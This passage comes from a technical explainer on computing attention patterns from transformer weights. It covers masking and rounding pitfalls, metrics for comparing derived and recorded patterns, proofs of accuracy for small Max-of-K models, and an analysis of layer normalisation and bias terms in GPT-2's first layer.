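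Masking after softmax gives later positions a share of the attention before removing them. In the first example row, the hidden position has a score of 6 and would take 0.934. Setting this weight to zero afterwards leaves 0.047, 0.017 and 0.002, which sum to only 0.066. Multiplying the hidden score by zero before softmax also fails, because the exponential of 0 is 1. The mask must also be applied before finding the maximum. Otherwise, subtracting a hidden score of 200 would make the visible scores so low that their exponentials round to zero.

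A row can have no visible positions when texts of different lengths are filled up with padding tokens and the mask hides the padding. The causal mask alone never causes this, since each position can see itself. The row maximum is then −∞, and subtracting −∞ from −∞ gives NaN. Programs that use a large negative number such as −10,000 instead of −∞ avoid the NaN, but the result is worse, because all the scores become zero after the subtraction and the row spreads its attention evenly over positions it should not see. The analyst should exclude such rows or set their attention weights to zero.

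Forgetting to divide by the square root of the head dimension makes attention patterns too sharp. For a head of dimension 64, correct scores of 3, 2 and 0 would become 24, 16 and 0, and the top weight would rise from 0.705 to 0.9997. Dividing twice would lower it to 0.389. Neither mistake changes how the keys rank, so checking which key gets the most attention doesn't reveal them.

In models with a learned extra term in the denominator, such as gpt-oss, the program must subtract the maximum from the learned number b as well as from the scores. With b = 2 and the scores 3, 2 and 0, the correct top weight is 0.560. If the program subtracts 3 from the scores but not from b, it gets 0.114.

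### How large a mismatch rounding can explain

Even a correct derivation will not match recorded attention exactly, because the two calculations round differently. The largest effect usually comes from the scores. If rounding changes each score in a row by at most e, the share of attention that moves is at most about e/2, as the previous section showed. The table gives this limit for a single rounding of each score:

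| Format | Error for scores near 10 | Attention moved | Error for scores near 1,000 | Attention moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0.0000005 | 0.00002% | 0.00003 | 0.0015% |
| fp16 | 0.004 | 0.2% | 0.25 | 12% |
| bfloat16 | 0.03 | 1.6% | 2 | 76% |

Queries and keys are rounded too, and the resulting error in the score depends on the size of the products in the dot product, which can be much larger than the score. Suppose a score of 10 is the sum of positive products worth 100 and negative ones worth −90. If the model stores queries and keys in bfloat16, each product can be off by about 0.8%, so the score can be off by up to 1.5. In fp32, the same rounding changes the score by at most about 0.00002.

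Saving the pattern in bfloat16 adds a little more rounding error. The weights 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035 become 0.7070, 0.2598 and 0.0352, so the row sums to 1.002 instead of 1.

For a head with scores of a few tens at most, two correct fp32 calculations should usually agree to about four decimal places. A difference of 0.01 in an attention weight therefore points to a mistake or a missing term. In bfloat16, rounding alone can cause a difference that large. Some software multiplies fp32 matrices in TF32, which keeps only as many significant digits as fp16, so the analyst should check this setting before expecting fp32 accuracy.

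With a small model, the analyst can check whether a mismatch comes from rounding or a wrong formula by repeating both the recording and the derivation in fp64. Rounding errors in fp64 are about 500 million times smaller than in fp32, so a mismatch due to rounding will practically disappear, while one due to a wrong formula will stay the same size.

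## Checking weight-derived attention in a one-layer model

An analyst can check the attention pattern derived from a head's parameters by running the model on text and comparing the derived pattern with the recorded one. What a mismatch means depends on whether the derivation kept every term.

If the calculation from the weights is meant to reproduce the model's full attention computation, its pattern must match the one recorded during a forward pass to within rounding error, because both are the same function of the same parameters. A larger mismatch means that the analyst made a mistake, such as transposing W_QK or forgetting a bias. A match confirms the algebra and the code but provides no new information about the head.

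If the analyst dropped or compressed some terms, for example by ignoring position, the patterns will differ even without a mistake. The size of the difference then measures how much the simplified account misses. It's best to get the full derivation to match first, because otherwise a programming error can look like a missing mechanism.

### Measuring the difference

Write A_j for the recorded attention weights in one row and B_j for the derived ones. Three measures are useful:

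maximum absolute difference = the largest |A_j − B_j| in the row

total variation distance = half the sum of |A_j − B_j| over the row

KL divergence = the sum of A_j × log(A_j / B_j) over the row

As before, the total variation distance is the share of attention in the wrong place. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the error in the logarithm of each attention weight, counting each key position in proportion to its recorded attention.

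The toy head from the section on position gives the scores 3, 2 and 0 for the text A B C, and 0, 5 and 0 for B A C. Suppose an analyst drops the position-position term, which adds 2 to whatever token is at position 1:

| Text | Full pattern | Without the term | Maximum difference | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C | 0.705, 0.260, 0.035 | 0.909, 0.045, 0.045 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.265 |
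| B A C | 0.007, 0.987, 0.007 | 0.045, 0.909, 0.045 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.055 |

The same error of 2 in one score moves 21% of the attention in the first text and 8% in the second, where A leads by a wide margin with or without the term. A mismatch measured on one set of texts may therefore poorly predict the mismatch on other texts.

With three positions, the maximum difference always equals the total variation distance. In longer rows, the maximum difference can miss errors that are small but numerous. If a row has 1,000 equal weights of 0.001 but should have 500 weights of 0.0015 and 500 of 0.0005, each weight is off by only 0.0005, yet a quarter of the attention is in the wrong place.

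Total variation distance can be small even when small attention weights have large relative errors. If an attention sink takes 0.9 of a row in both patterns, the distance can't exceed 0.1, even if the derivation gets the rest of the row entirely wrong. Removing the sink from both rows and rescaling them to sum to 1 lets the distance reflect these errors.

KL divergence is more sensitive to small weights, but only when the derived weight is too low. It becomes infinite if a derived weight is zero where the recorded one is not, which rounding alone can cause. A derived weight that is far too high at a position with almost no recorded attention affects the divergence only by lowering the other derived weights. Swapping the two patterns gives a different number, so the analyst has to state which comes first. Kamoda and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how much each term contributes to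 attention in GPT-2's first layer.

All three measures can miss errors in the scores when one position dominates. If one of two keys scores 12 higher than the other and the derivation gives a difference of 9, the derived scores are badly wrong, but the attention weights change by only about 0.0001. The analyst can find such errors by comparing score differences, which can be recovered from the logarithms of the recorded weights.

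Averaging over rows can also hide failures. The first row of every pattern matches automatically because its only visible position gets all the attention, and other short rows have few positions where a mismatch could occur. The analyst should therefore report the worst row as well as the average.

### The procedure

For a model with added position vectors and no normalisation, the comparison takes six steps:

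1. Compute the four score tables (token-token, token-position, position-token and position-position) from the parameters, including the division by √d_head.
2. Choose texts of several lengths, with some repeated tokens and some random ones. If the model has few possible inputs, use all of them.
3. For each text, add up the four table entries for every visible pair of positions, then apply the causal mask and softmax.
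4. Run the model on the same texts at the same precision and save its attention weights after softmax.
5. Compute the three measures for each row, and note the text and position where each is largest.
6. Once the patterns agree to within rounding error, remove or simplify one term at a time and repeat steps 3 and 5.

The derived scores should come from the tables. Computing queries and keys for each text instead would mostly repeat the forward pass, so the scores would match the model's even if the tables were wrong.

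When the full derivation fails, plotting recorded score differences against derived ones often shows why. If the points fall on a straight line with slope 1/√d_head, the analyst forgot to divide the derived scores by √d_head. If they fall on several parallel lines, one for each distance between positions, a positional term is probably missing. A mismatch that nearly disappears in fp64 comes from rounding (see the previous section).

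### A model that finds the largest number

The most thorough study of this kind is by Gross and colleagues. They used the small models introduced earlier, which output the largest of four integers (a task they call Max-of-K). The models have learned position vectors but no MLP layer, layer normalisation or biases, and their single head has 32 dimensions, as many as the residual stream. Training each of the 151 models took under an hour on a single processor core and used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The models' average accuracy over all possible inputs was 0.9992.

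The models answer at the last position, and two tables determine the attention from there (see the section on position). One contains 64 × 64 scores for pairs of tokens, and the other contains 64 × 4 scores for the key's position. These 4,352 numbers are enough to compute the attention weights for all 16.8 million inputs.

The token table's largest singular value is about 7,800 and its second largest about 13 (about 1,380 and 2.3 after the division by √32), so a single component accounts for nearly all of the table. On the query side, this component has almost the same value for all 64 tokens, about 0.124, compared with 0.125 for a perfectly constant unit vector. The scores therefore hardly depend on the query token.

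On the key side, the component rises steadily with the size of the number. The attention score increases by 1.236 on average each time the number increases by 1, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it.

A large singular value alone does not prove that a component matters, because it could come from a constant added to every score, which softmax cancels. In these models, the large singular value comes from the slope of the scores. If the scores rose in a straight line by 1.236 per step and averaged zero, the singular value would be about 8,300, slightly more than the measured 7,800, so a constant can contribute little.

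The value and output matrices then copy whatever the head attends to. Attending to any number above about 6 raises that number's output score more than any other number's. The smallest numbers are exceptions, but they can only be the right answer if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one input in 7,000. The query token also affects the output directly, without passing through the head, but this effect is small.

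### Predicting a pattern from one number

This account reduces the 4,352 numbers to a single slope, which we can use to predict the attention pattern for 10, 12, 11, 10. The number 11 scores 1.236 higher than 10, and 12 scores 2.472 higher than 10, so the exponentials are 1, 11.85, 3.44 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 17.29, gives attention weights of about 0.058, 0.685, 0.199 and 0.058.

These weights illustrate the average over 151 models and were not measured in any one of them. The slope has a standard deviation of 0.056 across models, which alone would put the weight on 12 between 0.67 and 0.70. The steps within a model also differ in size.

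The prediction leaves out the 31 minor components of the token table, none of which has a singular value above about 13. Together they therefore change a score by a root mean square of at most 0.2 over the table, after the division. If every score in a row is off by up to 0.2, at most about 10% of the attention moves.

The prediction also leaves out the position table, whose entries have an average size of 0.31. Removing that table barely changed accuracy (0.9993 instead of 0.9992), so Gross and colleagues conclude that position is unimportant to how the models work.

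That is true of the answers, but less so of the attention pattern. If the position table raised or lowered each score by 0.31, the weight on 12 in the example could be as low as 0.54 or as high as 0.80. The model would still answer correctly as long as 12 had the highest output score. Accuracy is therefore a coarser test of derived attention than comparing the patterns, though it shows which errors matter for the task.

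### Turning scores into guarantees

Running a model on every input gives its exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues asked whether understanding the head makes it possible to guarantee a level of accuracy with much less computation. Each of their proofs has two parts. The first is a theorem that, for any model with this architecture, a certain calculation never returns more than the true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation on one model. They measure the length of a proof by the number of operations in the calculation.

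The model is correct when the largest number in the input has a higher output score than every other number. Take one wrong answer, w. For each key token, let v_j be the amount by which attending to it raises the output score of w relative to that of the right answer. The head's total effect is the attention-weighted average of these amounts:

push towards w = (sum of exp(s_j) × v_j) / (sum of exp(s_j))

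The model avoids w if this push is negative, leaving aside the small contributions from position and from the query token's direct effect.

An average can't exceed its largest term, so that term is an upper limit on the push. But the push would only reach this limit if all the attention went to the worst token. A head that ignored the largest number could get every input wrong, so the accuracy guaranteed by this limit alone would be zero. A useful proof also has to take the attention scores into account.

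Convexity makes this possible without checking every input. For a made-up example, suppose that in the text 10, 12, 11, 10 the wrong answer in question is 11, and that v is −20 for 12, 20 for 11 and 0 for 10. The slope of 1.236 gives the following results for this text and two simpler ones:

| Text | Numerator | Denominator | Push towards 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 10, 10 | −236.9 | 14.85 | −16.0 |
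| 11, 12, 11, 10 | −99.2 | 19.73 | −5.0 |
| 10, 12, 11, 10 | −168.1 | 17.29 | −9.7 |

In the last row, the numerator and denominator are each the average of those in the two rows above, so the fraction lies between the other two. If positions affect the scores, both averages become weighted averages with the same weights, and the fraction still lies between the other two. Therefore, if the model avoids the wrong answer in both simpler texts, it must also avoid it in the mixed one.

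Repeating this replacement reduces the proof to "pure" sequences, which contain the largest number, the query token and at most one other number. It is then enough to check two extreme token orders, one with the copies of that other number in the positions with the highest positional scores and one with them in the positions with the lowest.

This leaves 178,816 combinations of largest number, query token, third number and number of copies. Their number grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. On average, it guarantees an accuracy of 0.953.

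The gap between 0.953 and the true 0.9992 comes partly from how the proof counts correct answers. Suppose the largest number is 40 and appears once, the query token is 7, and the two remaining positions hold numbers below 40. If the check succeeds for 38 of the 40 candidates, the proof counts only the inputs where both remaining positions hold one of those 38, which is 3 × 38² = 4,332 out of 3 × 40² = 4,800. It treats the other 468 as wrong, although the model may answer most of them correctly.

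### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

A shorter proof has to avoid looping over three tokens at once. Gross and colleagues did this by treating all numbers far enough below the largest as equally bad.

One of their models shows why this works. Attending fully to a smaller number can favour some wrong answer by about 43 points of output score, while attending to the largest number usually favours the right answer by at least 7. A number just below the largest gets about a third as much attention, which reduces the 43 points to around 13, still enough to cause a mistake. The effect falls to 1.1 points for a number three below the largest and 0.3 for a number four below, so beyond a small gap it hardly matters which smaller number is present. In this model, the necessary gap was usually between 1 and 5, and the inputs excluded for having a smaller gap made up about 6.9% of the total.

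The resulting sub-cubic proof guarantees 0.702 with the mean+diff trick and 0.349 without it. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of a sum f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can only vary two of the three inputs at a time. If it minimises f and g separately, it may use a different value of y for each, which can't happen in the real sum. For example, if f is y and g is −y, with y between 0 and 63, the sum is always 0, but the separate minima add up to −63. The trick avoids most of this loss by averaging one function over the input the two don't share, then moving that average into the other function before minimising. Centring the position vectors uses the same idea.

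Another variant of the proof avoids computing the full table of token-pair scores by using only the table's leading components and a bound on the remaining error. It guarantees 0.675.

| Proof | Estimated operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 34 million | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank scores | 4 million | 0.675 |
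| Sub-cubic, scores bounded from the separate matrices | 2 million | 0.316 |

The low-rank proof takes more operations than the ordinary sub-cubic one, because it saves operations on the score table only when the vocabulary is larger. Even then, it has to multiply out the value-output table, for which Gross and colleagues found no shortcut.

The guarantees depend on the proofs as much as on the models, all of which answer nearly every input correctly. They also depend on how well the simplified account fits each model. For proofs that rely on a rank-one score table, the guarantee was higher in models whose tables were closer to rank one. With the simplest error bound, the ratio of the first two singular values accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantee between models.

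### Why worst-case errors compound

The last row of the table shows the main obstacle to shortening such proofs. Removing the leading components leaves an error term in the score table, which is the product of what remains of four matrices: the query token's embeddings, W_Q, W_K^T and the key token's embeddings. A proof must bound how much this term can change the difference between two scores in the same row.

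Multiplying out all four matrices gives the exact answer, but it takes the computation that the proof is supposed to avoid. Gross and colleagues compared several cheaper limits in one model. Converted to attention scores by dividing by √32, they are:

| Method | Largest change in a score difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply everything out (exact) | 0.33 |
| Multiply some matrices, bound the rest entry by entry | 1.0 |
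| Largest singular value of the full product | 1.9 |
| Product of the four matrices' largest singular values | 7.6 |
| Bound all four entry by entry, without multiplying | 17 |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms | 483 |

In this model, raising the key number by one raises its score by about 1.22, so the true error of 0.33 is about a quarter of a step. With an error limit of 17, the proof cannot rule out that a number 14 below the largest gets a higher score. A limit of 483 is useless, since the scores of 0 and 63 differ by only about 77.

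The limits grow because each one must allow for errors that all add up in the same direction. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, here of 32 terms. If the terms have random signs and a size of 1, the sum is typically about √32, or 5.7, but in the worst case it is 32. A product of four matrices involves three such sums in succession, so the worst case can exceed the typical one by a factor of about 5.7³, or 180. This worst case almost never occurs, but the sizes of the separate matrices don't rule it out.

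The leftover matrices look much like noise. When Gross and colleagues replaced their entries with random values from the same distributions, the largest change in a score difference averaged about 0.23. The actual matrices give 0.33, which is clearly higher, so the error term is not entirely random. The error is largest for high numbers, perhaps because a high maximum in a random input tends to be further ahead of the other numbers, so errors there affect the model's output less.

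Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why random errors cancel. If so, better interpretability would not solve the problem. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic guarantees about typical behaviour. These could rely on the expected cancellation, but they would not rule out rare inputs on which the errors add up.

An analyst who only wants attention patterns can avoid compounding errors more easily. Multiplying out the matrices gives the exact scores if the vocabulary is small enough for the computation to be feasible, and the analyst can then measure the error of a simplified account directly.

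### Longer inputs and later work

The cubic proof is most useful when running every input is impossible. Gross and colleagues also trained 604 models on other versions of the task, with 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 0.884, while the accuracy estimated from samples was about 0.995.

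These guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but both the models and the proof calculations use floating-point numbers. A complete proof would also have to bound the rounding errors, which Gross and colleagues left for future work.

Later researchers have used such proofs to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier program that takes a model's parameters and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed level of performance. A tighter guarantee indicates a more accurate explanation, and a shorter calculation indicates a simpler one. But the result also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. For example, the two sub-cubic guarantees of 0.349 and 0.702 use almost the same explanation of the head but group a sum differently.

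*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to models trained on group operations, where a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee for the same proof length. According to the paper, the main bottleneck is that researchers must write a proof by hand for every model and task. It proposes building proofs from a crosscoder, a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations at many layers from one sparse list of features. If researchers had a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof, they could apply the method to any model for which they can train a crosscoder.

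The recipe works for a real but small language model with 33 million parameters, but the error limits it guarantees for the whole model are too loose to be informative. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's error limit by the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, then adds a new error. If every layer can at most triple a difference and adds an error of 1, the limit grows from 1 to 4, 13 and 40 over four layers.

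*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* obtains non-vacuous guarantees within a single MLP layer. Much of the error there arises when several features act on the same neuron. Training the crosscoder with a penalty for this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The explicit error formula covers only MLP layers, so it does not yet provide a comparable guarantee for attention patterns.

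## Layer normalisation, biases and the first layer of GPT-2

Unlike the models in the previous section, GPT-2 has layer normalisation and bias vectors. An analyst can still calculate its first-layer attention scores exactly from its parameters. But the scores no longer split cleanly into token and position contributions, so they are harder to tabulate and interpret.

### Folding the linear part into the weights

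Layer normalisation rescales each residual stream vector before a layer uses it. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries from every entry, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. For example, the entries 4, 2 and 0 have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.63, so they become 1.22, 0 and −1.22 before the gain and bias. The entries 8, 4 and 0 give the same result, because dividing by σ removes the vector's overall size.

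In matrix form, this is

LN(x) = x C G / σ(x) + β

C is the matrix that subtracts the average, G has the gains on its diagonal, and β is the bias. (Implementations also add a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero.) Everything except σ(x) is linear, so the analyst can merge it with the query matrix and the query bias b_Q:

LN(x) W_Q + b_Q = x (C G W_Q) / σ(x) + (β W_Q + b_Q)

A step called folding replaces W_Q with C G W_Q and b_Q with β W_Q + b_Q, and does the same for the keys. It leaves every score unchanged, and TransformerLens offers it as an option. Anyone coding it by hand must multiply β by the original W_Q, not the folded one. In the rest of this section, W_Q, W_K, W_QK and the biases are the folded versions.

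According to *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023, including the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, use a simpler variant of layer normalisation called RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting their average, so only the gains need folding into the weights.

### One divisor for each token and position

Folding leaves only the division by σ. Ignoring biases for now, the score in a model with added position vectors is

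s_ij = (e_a + p_i) W_QK (e_b + p_j)^T / (σ_i σ_j √d_head)

where σ_i is the standard deviation of the entries of e_a + p_i, and σ_j that of e_b + p_j. The top of the fraction still splits into the four terms from the section on position. The divisors do not, because each depends on a token and a position together.

Suppose two key tokens, A and B, each contribute 6 to the score before the division by σ_j, and their shared position contributes another 6. The entries have a variance of 3 for A, 8 for B and 1 for the position vector. If tokens and positions are uncorrelated, the variances add, so σ_j is √4 = 2 for A and √9 = 3 for B. A then scores 12/2 = 6 and B scores 12/3 = 4. The same position adds 3 to A's score but only 2 to B's.

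The position also changes how much the tokens themselves contribute. At a position whose vector has a variance of 6, the divisors rise to 3 and 3.74. The tokens' contributions fall from 3 and 2 to 2 and 1.60, so A's lead shrinks from 1 to 0.40.

None of this prevents an exact calculation. For token a at position i,

σ_i² = var(e_a) + var(p_i) + 2 cov(e_a, p_i)

and the analyst can compute all three parts from the parameters. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, so there are about 51 million divisors, which take up around 200 megabytes in fp32. Kamoda and colleagues found that the covariances are small, on average 46 times smaller than the variance of a token embedding. The squared divisor is therefore close to a sum of one number for the token and one for the position, but its square root is not.

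Using the same divisor σ everywhere is simpler but introduces error. In GPT-2 small's first layer, σ mostly lies between 0.15 and 0.175, so the midpoint is off by up to about 8%. For a score of 5, that is an error of up to 0.4, and errors of that size throughout a row could misplace up to 19% of the row's attention.

The query's divisor σ_i is the same for the whole row, so without a query bias it makes the attention pattern sharper or flatter but does not change which keys score highest.

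### Rotary models and normalised queries

Rotary models avoid this complication because they add no position vectors to the residual stream. In their first layer, the vector that enters normalisation is the token embedding alone, so the divisor depends only on the token. The analyst can divide each row of E by its own σ once. If Ê is the result, the score table for each offset is

S(offset) = Ê W_Q R(offset) W_K^T Ê^T / √d_head

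This is exact for a model without biases, and it needs one divisor per token instead of one for each combination of token and position. The same simplification applies to ALiBi, which also adds no position vectors to the residual stream.

Some models also normalise queries and keys after computing them. *Bug or Feature$^2$* gives the image generators Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX as examples, and says that this extra normalisation stabilises mixed-precision training. With all gains equal to 1, RMSNorm gives every query and key a length of √d_head. The score is then √d_head × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the query and the key. With a head dimension of 64, every score lies between −8 and 8, however large W_Q and W_K become, though learned gains can widen this range.

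If there are no biases, dividing the residual stream vector by σ also divides the query by σ. Normalising the query then cancels this factor.

However, W_QK no longer determines the scores, because the length of each query depends on W_Q alone and the length of each key on W_K alone. The analyst has to compute the queries and keys separately, normalise them and then take their dot products. In the first layer of a rotary model, each token still has only one query and one key, and the score table at any offset still has rank at most d_head.

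### The six terms in GPT-2's first layer

GPT-2 adds a bias to its queries and another to its keys. As explained earlier, softmax cancels the key bias, including the part of β that the analyst folded into it, but not the query bias b_Q. Kamoda and colleagues therefore split the score into six terms:

s_ij = [(e_a W_QK e_b^T + e_a W_QK p_j^T + p_i W_QK e_b^T + p_i W_QK p_j^T) / (σ_i σ_j) + (c e_b^T + c p_j^T) / σ_j] / √d_head

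Here c = b_Q W_K^T is a vector of 768 numbers for each head. The first four terms are the token-token, token-position, position-token and position-position terms. The last two are a bias-token term and a bias-position term, which depend only on the key's token and position, so they change a key's score by the same amount for every query.

The query's divisor σ_i applies only to the first four terms. A larger σ_i therefore reduces them relative to the bias terms and can change which key scores highest.

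Many recent models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, have no biases in these matrices, so this part of the analysis does not apply to them.

### Which tokens the heads prefer

Kamoda and colleagues first plotted the token-token term as a grid for a random sample of tokens and saw two kinds of head. In head 1 (numbering starts at 0), the highest values lie on the diagonal, where the query token and the key token are the same. They reach about 16 after division by √d_head = 8. Head 7 has no such diagonal, and its values range only from about −4 to 4.

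Head 7 instead gives high scores to tokens that combine with the query token to form a word or name. The earlier example with "iens" came from this head. For " Korea", the top token is " North", and " South" is third. For " chloride", the top eight include " aluminum", " copper" and " sodium".

To test this over the whole vocabulary, they compared the token-token term with how often each token comes directly before the query token in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The measure, AUROC, is 1 if the tokens that precede the query token all score higher than every other token, and about 0.5 if the scores are unrelated to what precedes it. Averaged over all query tokens, it was 0.88 for head 7 and 0.40 for head 1. A head that attends to copies of the current token should have a low AUROC, because a token rarely follows itself.

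Some of head 7's result could come from favouring common tokens regardless of the query. Common tokens precede almost everything, so a head that did only this would also score above 0.5. Kamoda and colleagues do not compare against such a baseline, but the examples above are too specific to be explained by a general preference for common tokens.

The bias-token term tends to favour rare tokens. Its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68 in head 7 and −0.31 in head 1. Rare tokens have embeddings with a higher variance, but this does not explain the preference, because layer normalisation divides by σ and so makes all embeddings almost equally long. This also largely removes the earlier objection that tokens with long embeddings get high scores whatever the head does.

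### How the position terms favour nearby tokens

The bias-position term rises almost steadily with the key's position, so it is highest for the nearest visible keys. A linear rise of m per position has the same effect as ALiBi's penalty of −m(i − j), because that penalty equals mj − mi and softmax cancels mi. GPT-2 therefore learned in training roughly the same penalty that ALiBi has built in.

The position-position term oscillates as the key's position changes, but it is also high for nearby tokens. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and applied softmax, nearly all the attention fell on the most recent positions, and the oscillation almost disappeared. Since the divisor also depends on the token, they used its average over the vocabulary at each position, and checked the position-position term with the divisor's smallest and largest values too.

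### The first and last positions

The position vectors have roughly the same variance, except at the two ends. The variance is exceptionally high at the first position, which raises the first token's score. The positional part of that score is negative before the division by σ_j, and a large divisor brings a negative number closer to zero. If the first position and another one both had −4 before the division, and divisors of 4 and 1 respectively, their scores would be −1 and −4, and the first position would get about 20 times as much attention.

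All 12 heads in the layer share this divisor, so it can support an attention sink in any of them. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that this is its purpose. But the effect depends on the sign of the score, since a large divisor lowers a positive score. This effect also competes with the bias-position term, which increasingly favours recent tokens as the text gets longer. At query position 500, the position terms of head 7 leave the first token with almost no attention.

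The last of GPT-2's 1,024 positions has an exceptionally low variance, and its position-position term stays close to zero for every key. This is probably due to a lack of training, since no later token can attend to this position and the model never had to predict a 1,025th token. An analyst comparing derived with recorded patterns should treat the last row separately, because its behaviour is a poor guide to the other rows.

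### Checking the terms against text

Kamoda and colleagues compared the position terms with recorded attention from position 500 in texts from OpenWebText. For head 7, the average recorded weights were close to the prediction, with most of the attention on the nearest tokens. For head 1, the position terms predicted that position 500 would attend mainly to itself, but the recorded pattern was clearly different.

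The token-token term explains the difference. In head 1, the position terms vary by only about 5 points over most of the text, while the token-token term can add up to 16 points for a copy of the query token. Position 500 gets this bonus because it holds the query token itself, but every earlier copy gets it too. Those copies reduce the attention on position 500, and a prediction from positions alone cannot account for them.

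In head 7, the token-token term is smaller, and its effects largely average out over many texts. The good match is therefore with the head's average behaviour, but in any one text, a token such as " sap" before "iens" could still change the pattern considerably.

To find out which terms matter, Kamoda and colleagues removed one term at a time from the scores, applied softmax again and measured the KL divergence between the altered and the original pattern. They reported heads 1 and 7 at every query position:

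| Term | Contribution by the KL test |
|---|---|
| Token-token | Relatively high |
| Position-position | Relatively high |
| Bias-position | Relatively high |
| Bias-token | High |
| Token-position | Lower |
| Position-token | Lower |

So the two terms that combine a token with a position matter least. Apart from the divisors, GPT-2's first layer handles a token's identity and its position largely separately.

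The KL test has limits. The divergence takes the altered pattern as its first argument, so it is largest when removing a term moves attention to positions that the head normally ignores. Removing terms one at a time can also understate the importance of terms with overlapping effects. The bias-position and position-position terms both favour nearby tokens, so when one is removed, the other can still keep attention close to the query.

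These results describe only part of how the layer joins word fragments. They account for attention to tokens that are both nearby and related, but Kamoda and colleagues do not explain how the model avoids joining tokens when a word is already complete.

### Separating content from position

Since the divisor is all that ties tokens to positions on the key side, a good approximation of it restores the separation. For a query at position i and a key token b at position j, the key without its bias is approximately

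(e_b + p_j) W_K / σ(e_b + p_j) ≈ (e_b + p_i) W_K / σ(e_b + p_i) + (p_j − p_i) W_K / σ̄_j

The first part, which does not depend on j, is the key that token b would have at the query's own position. The second part corrects for the actual position and does not depend on b. Here σ̄_j is the divisor at position j for a token embedding of typical length. The query keeps its exact value.

At the query's own position, j = i, the correction is zero and the formula is exact. It remains accurate at nearby positions, where most first-layer heads in GPT-2 small put most of their attention. For six of these heads, the total variation distance between the approximate and true patterns is typically about 0.05, or 5% of the attention. This is much less than the worst case for a constant divisor.

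With the key in two parts, the exponential of each score becomes a product of a position factor and a content factor. Dividing the position factors by their sum gives the positional kernel P_j, which is the pattern the head would have if every token in the text were the same. Writing f_j for the content factor of the token at position j, the attention weight is

A_ij = P_j f_j / (P_1 f_1 + P_2 f_2 + … + P_i f_i)

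In GPT-2's first layer, the kernels depend only weakly on the query token. Many also keep their shape when the query moves along the text. The table shows where each group of heads attends, alongside the AUROC values from Kamoda and colleagues:

| Heads | Where they attend | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | Mainly the previous five tokens | 0.63, 0.69, 0.88 |
| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Widely, with a decay over about 50 tokens | 0.73, 0.55, 0.79, 0.44, 0.40, 0.62 |
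| 1, 5 | Copies of the current token | 0.40, 0.29 |
| 11 | Role unclear | 0.81 |

Token preferences alone are therefore a poor guide to which heads join word fragments. Head 6 has a higher AUROC than heads 3 and 4, but it spreads its attention too widely to focus on the previous token.

### Denominators that hardly vary

The softmax denominator normally varies from text to text, but for heads with wide kernels it turns out to be almost constant.

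In the last formula, the denominator is an average of the content factors, weighted by the kernel. If the tokens were independent draws from a fixed distribution, its variance would be

variance of the denominator = (P_1² + P_2² + … + P_i²) × variance of f

The sum of squares is small when the kernel is spread out. It is 0.2 for a kernel that weights five tokens equally, and about 0.01 for one that decays exponentially over 50 tokens. If f has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the denominator has a standard deviation of 0.22 for the five-token kernel and 0.05 for the exponential one.

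By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a quantity differs from its average by more than t is at most its variance divided by t². With these numbers, the denominator for the wide kernel is off by more than 0.2 in at most about 6% of cases. For the short kernel, the limit is above 100%, so it doesn't rule out frequent errors of that size.

The denominators of GPT-2's six wide heads are fairly stable across web pages and books, even though real text does not consist of independent draws. Heads 6 and 8 vary most. Head 6 favours keywords and head 8 favours common function words, so their denominators change with the mix of words in the text. The marker at the start of a text has a large content factor, which raises the denominator over roughly the first 50 tokens.

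An analyst can therefore run the model once on a single calibration text with an average share of keywords, using " the" as the query token, and record each wide head's denominator. The analyst can then calculate the weight on a token without running the model again, by multiplying its kernel value by its content factor and dividing by the recorded denominator. Because the six kernels are similar, the analyst can also add up what the heads write to the residual stream. The total is roughly a weighted count of the words among the last 50 tokens.

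This count predicts the behaviour of neurons in the next MLP layer. For each of the 3,072 neurons, the analyst can list which tokens push its input up or down. About 100 neurons respond strongly to at least one token. One of them distinguishes British from American spelling: " favour", " centre" and " Labour" push its input up, while " favor", " center" and " color" push it down. For a neuron that responds to religious texts, the predicted input followed the real one through a text but was off by about 0.5 at individual points. The prediction is accurate enough to show roughly when the neuron is active, but not to replace the exact calculation.

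These heads therefore cannot be fully explained from the weights alone. The weights determine the denominator exactly for any given text, but whether typical texts give nearly the same denominator also depends on how often words occur. A list of word frequencies might replace the calibration text, but it would still be information about text rather than about the model. Only a little of this information is needed, since the denominators from one text also work for texts on unrelated subjects.

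### Models without layer normalisation

Another way to deal with the divisor is to remove it from the model. If every σ is the same constant, the analyst can fold it into the weights too. The first-layer scores then split exactly into the six terms, each with its own table or list.

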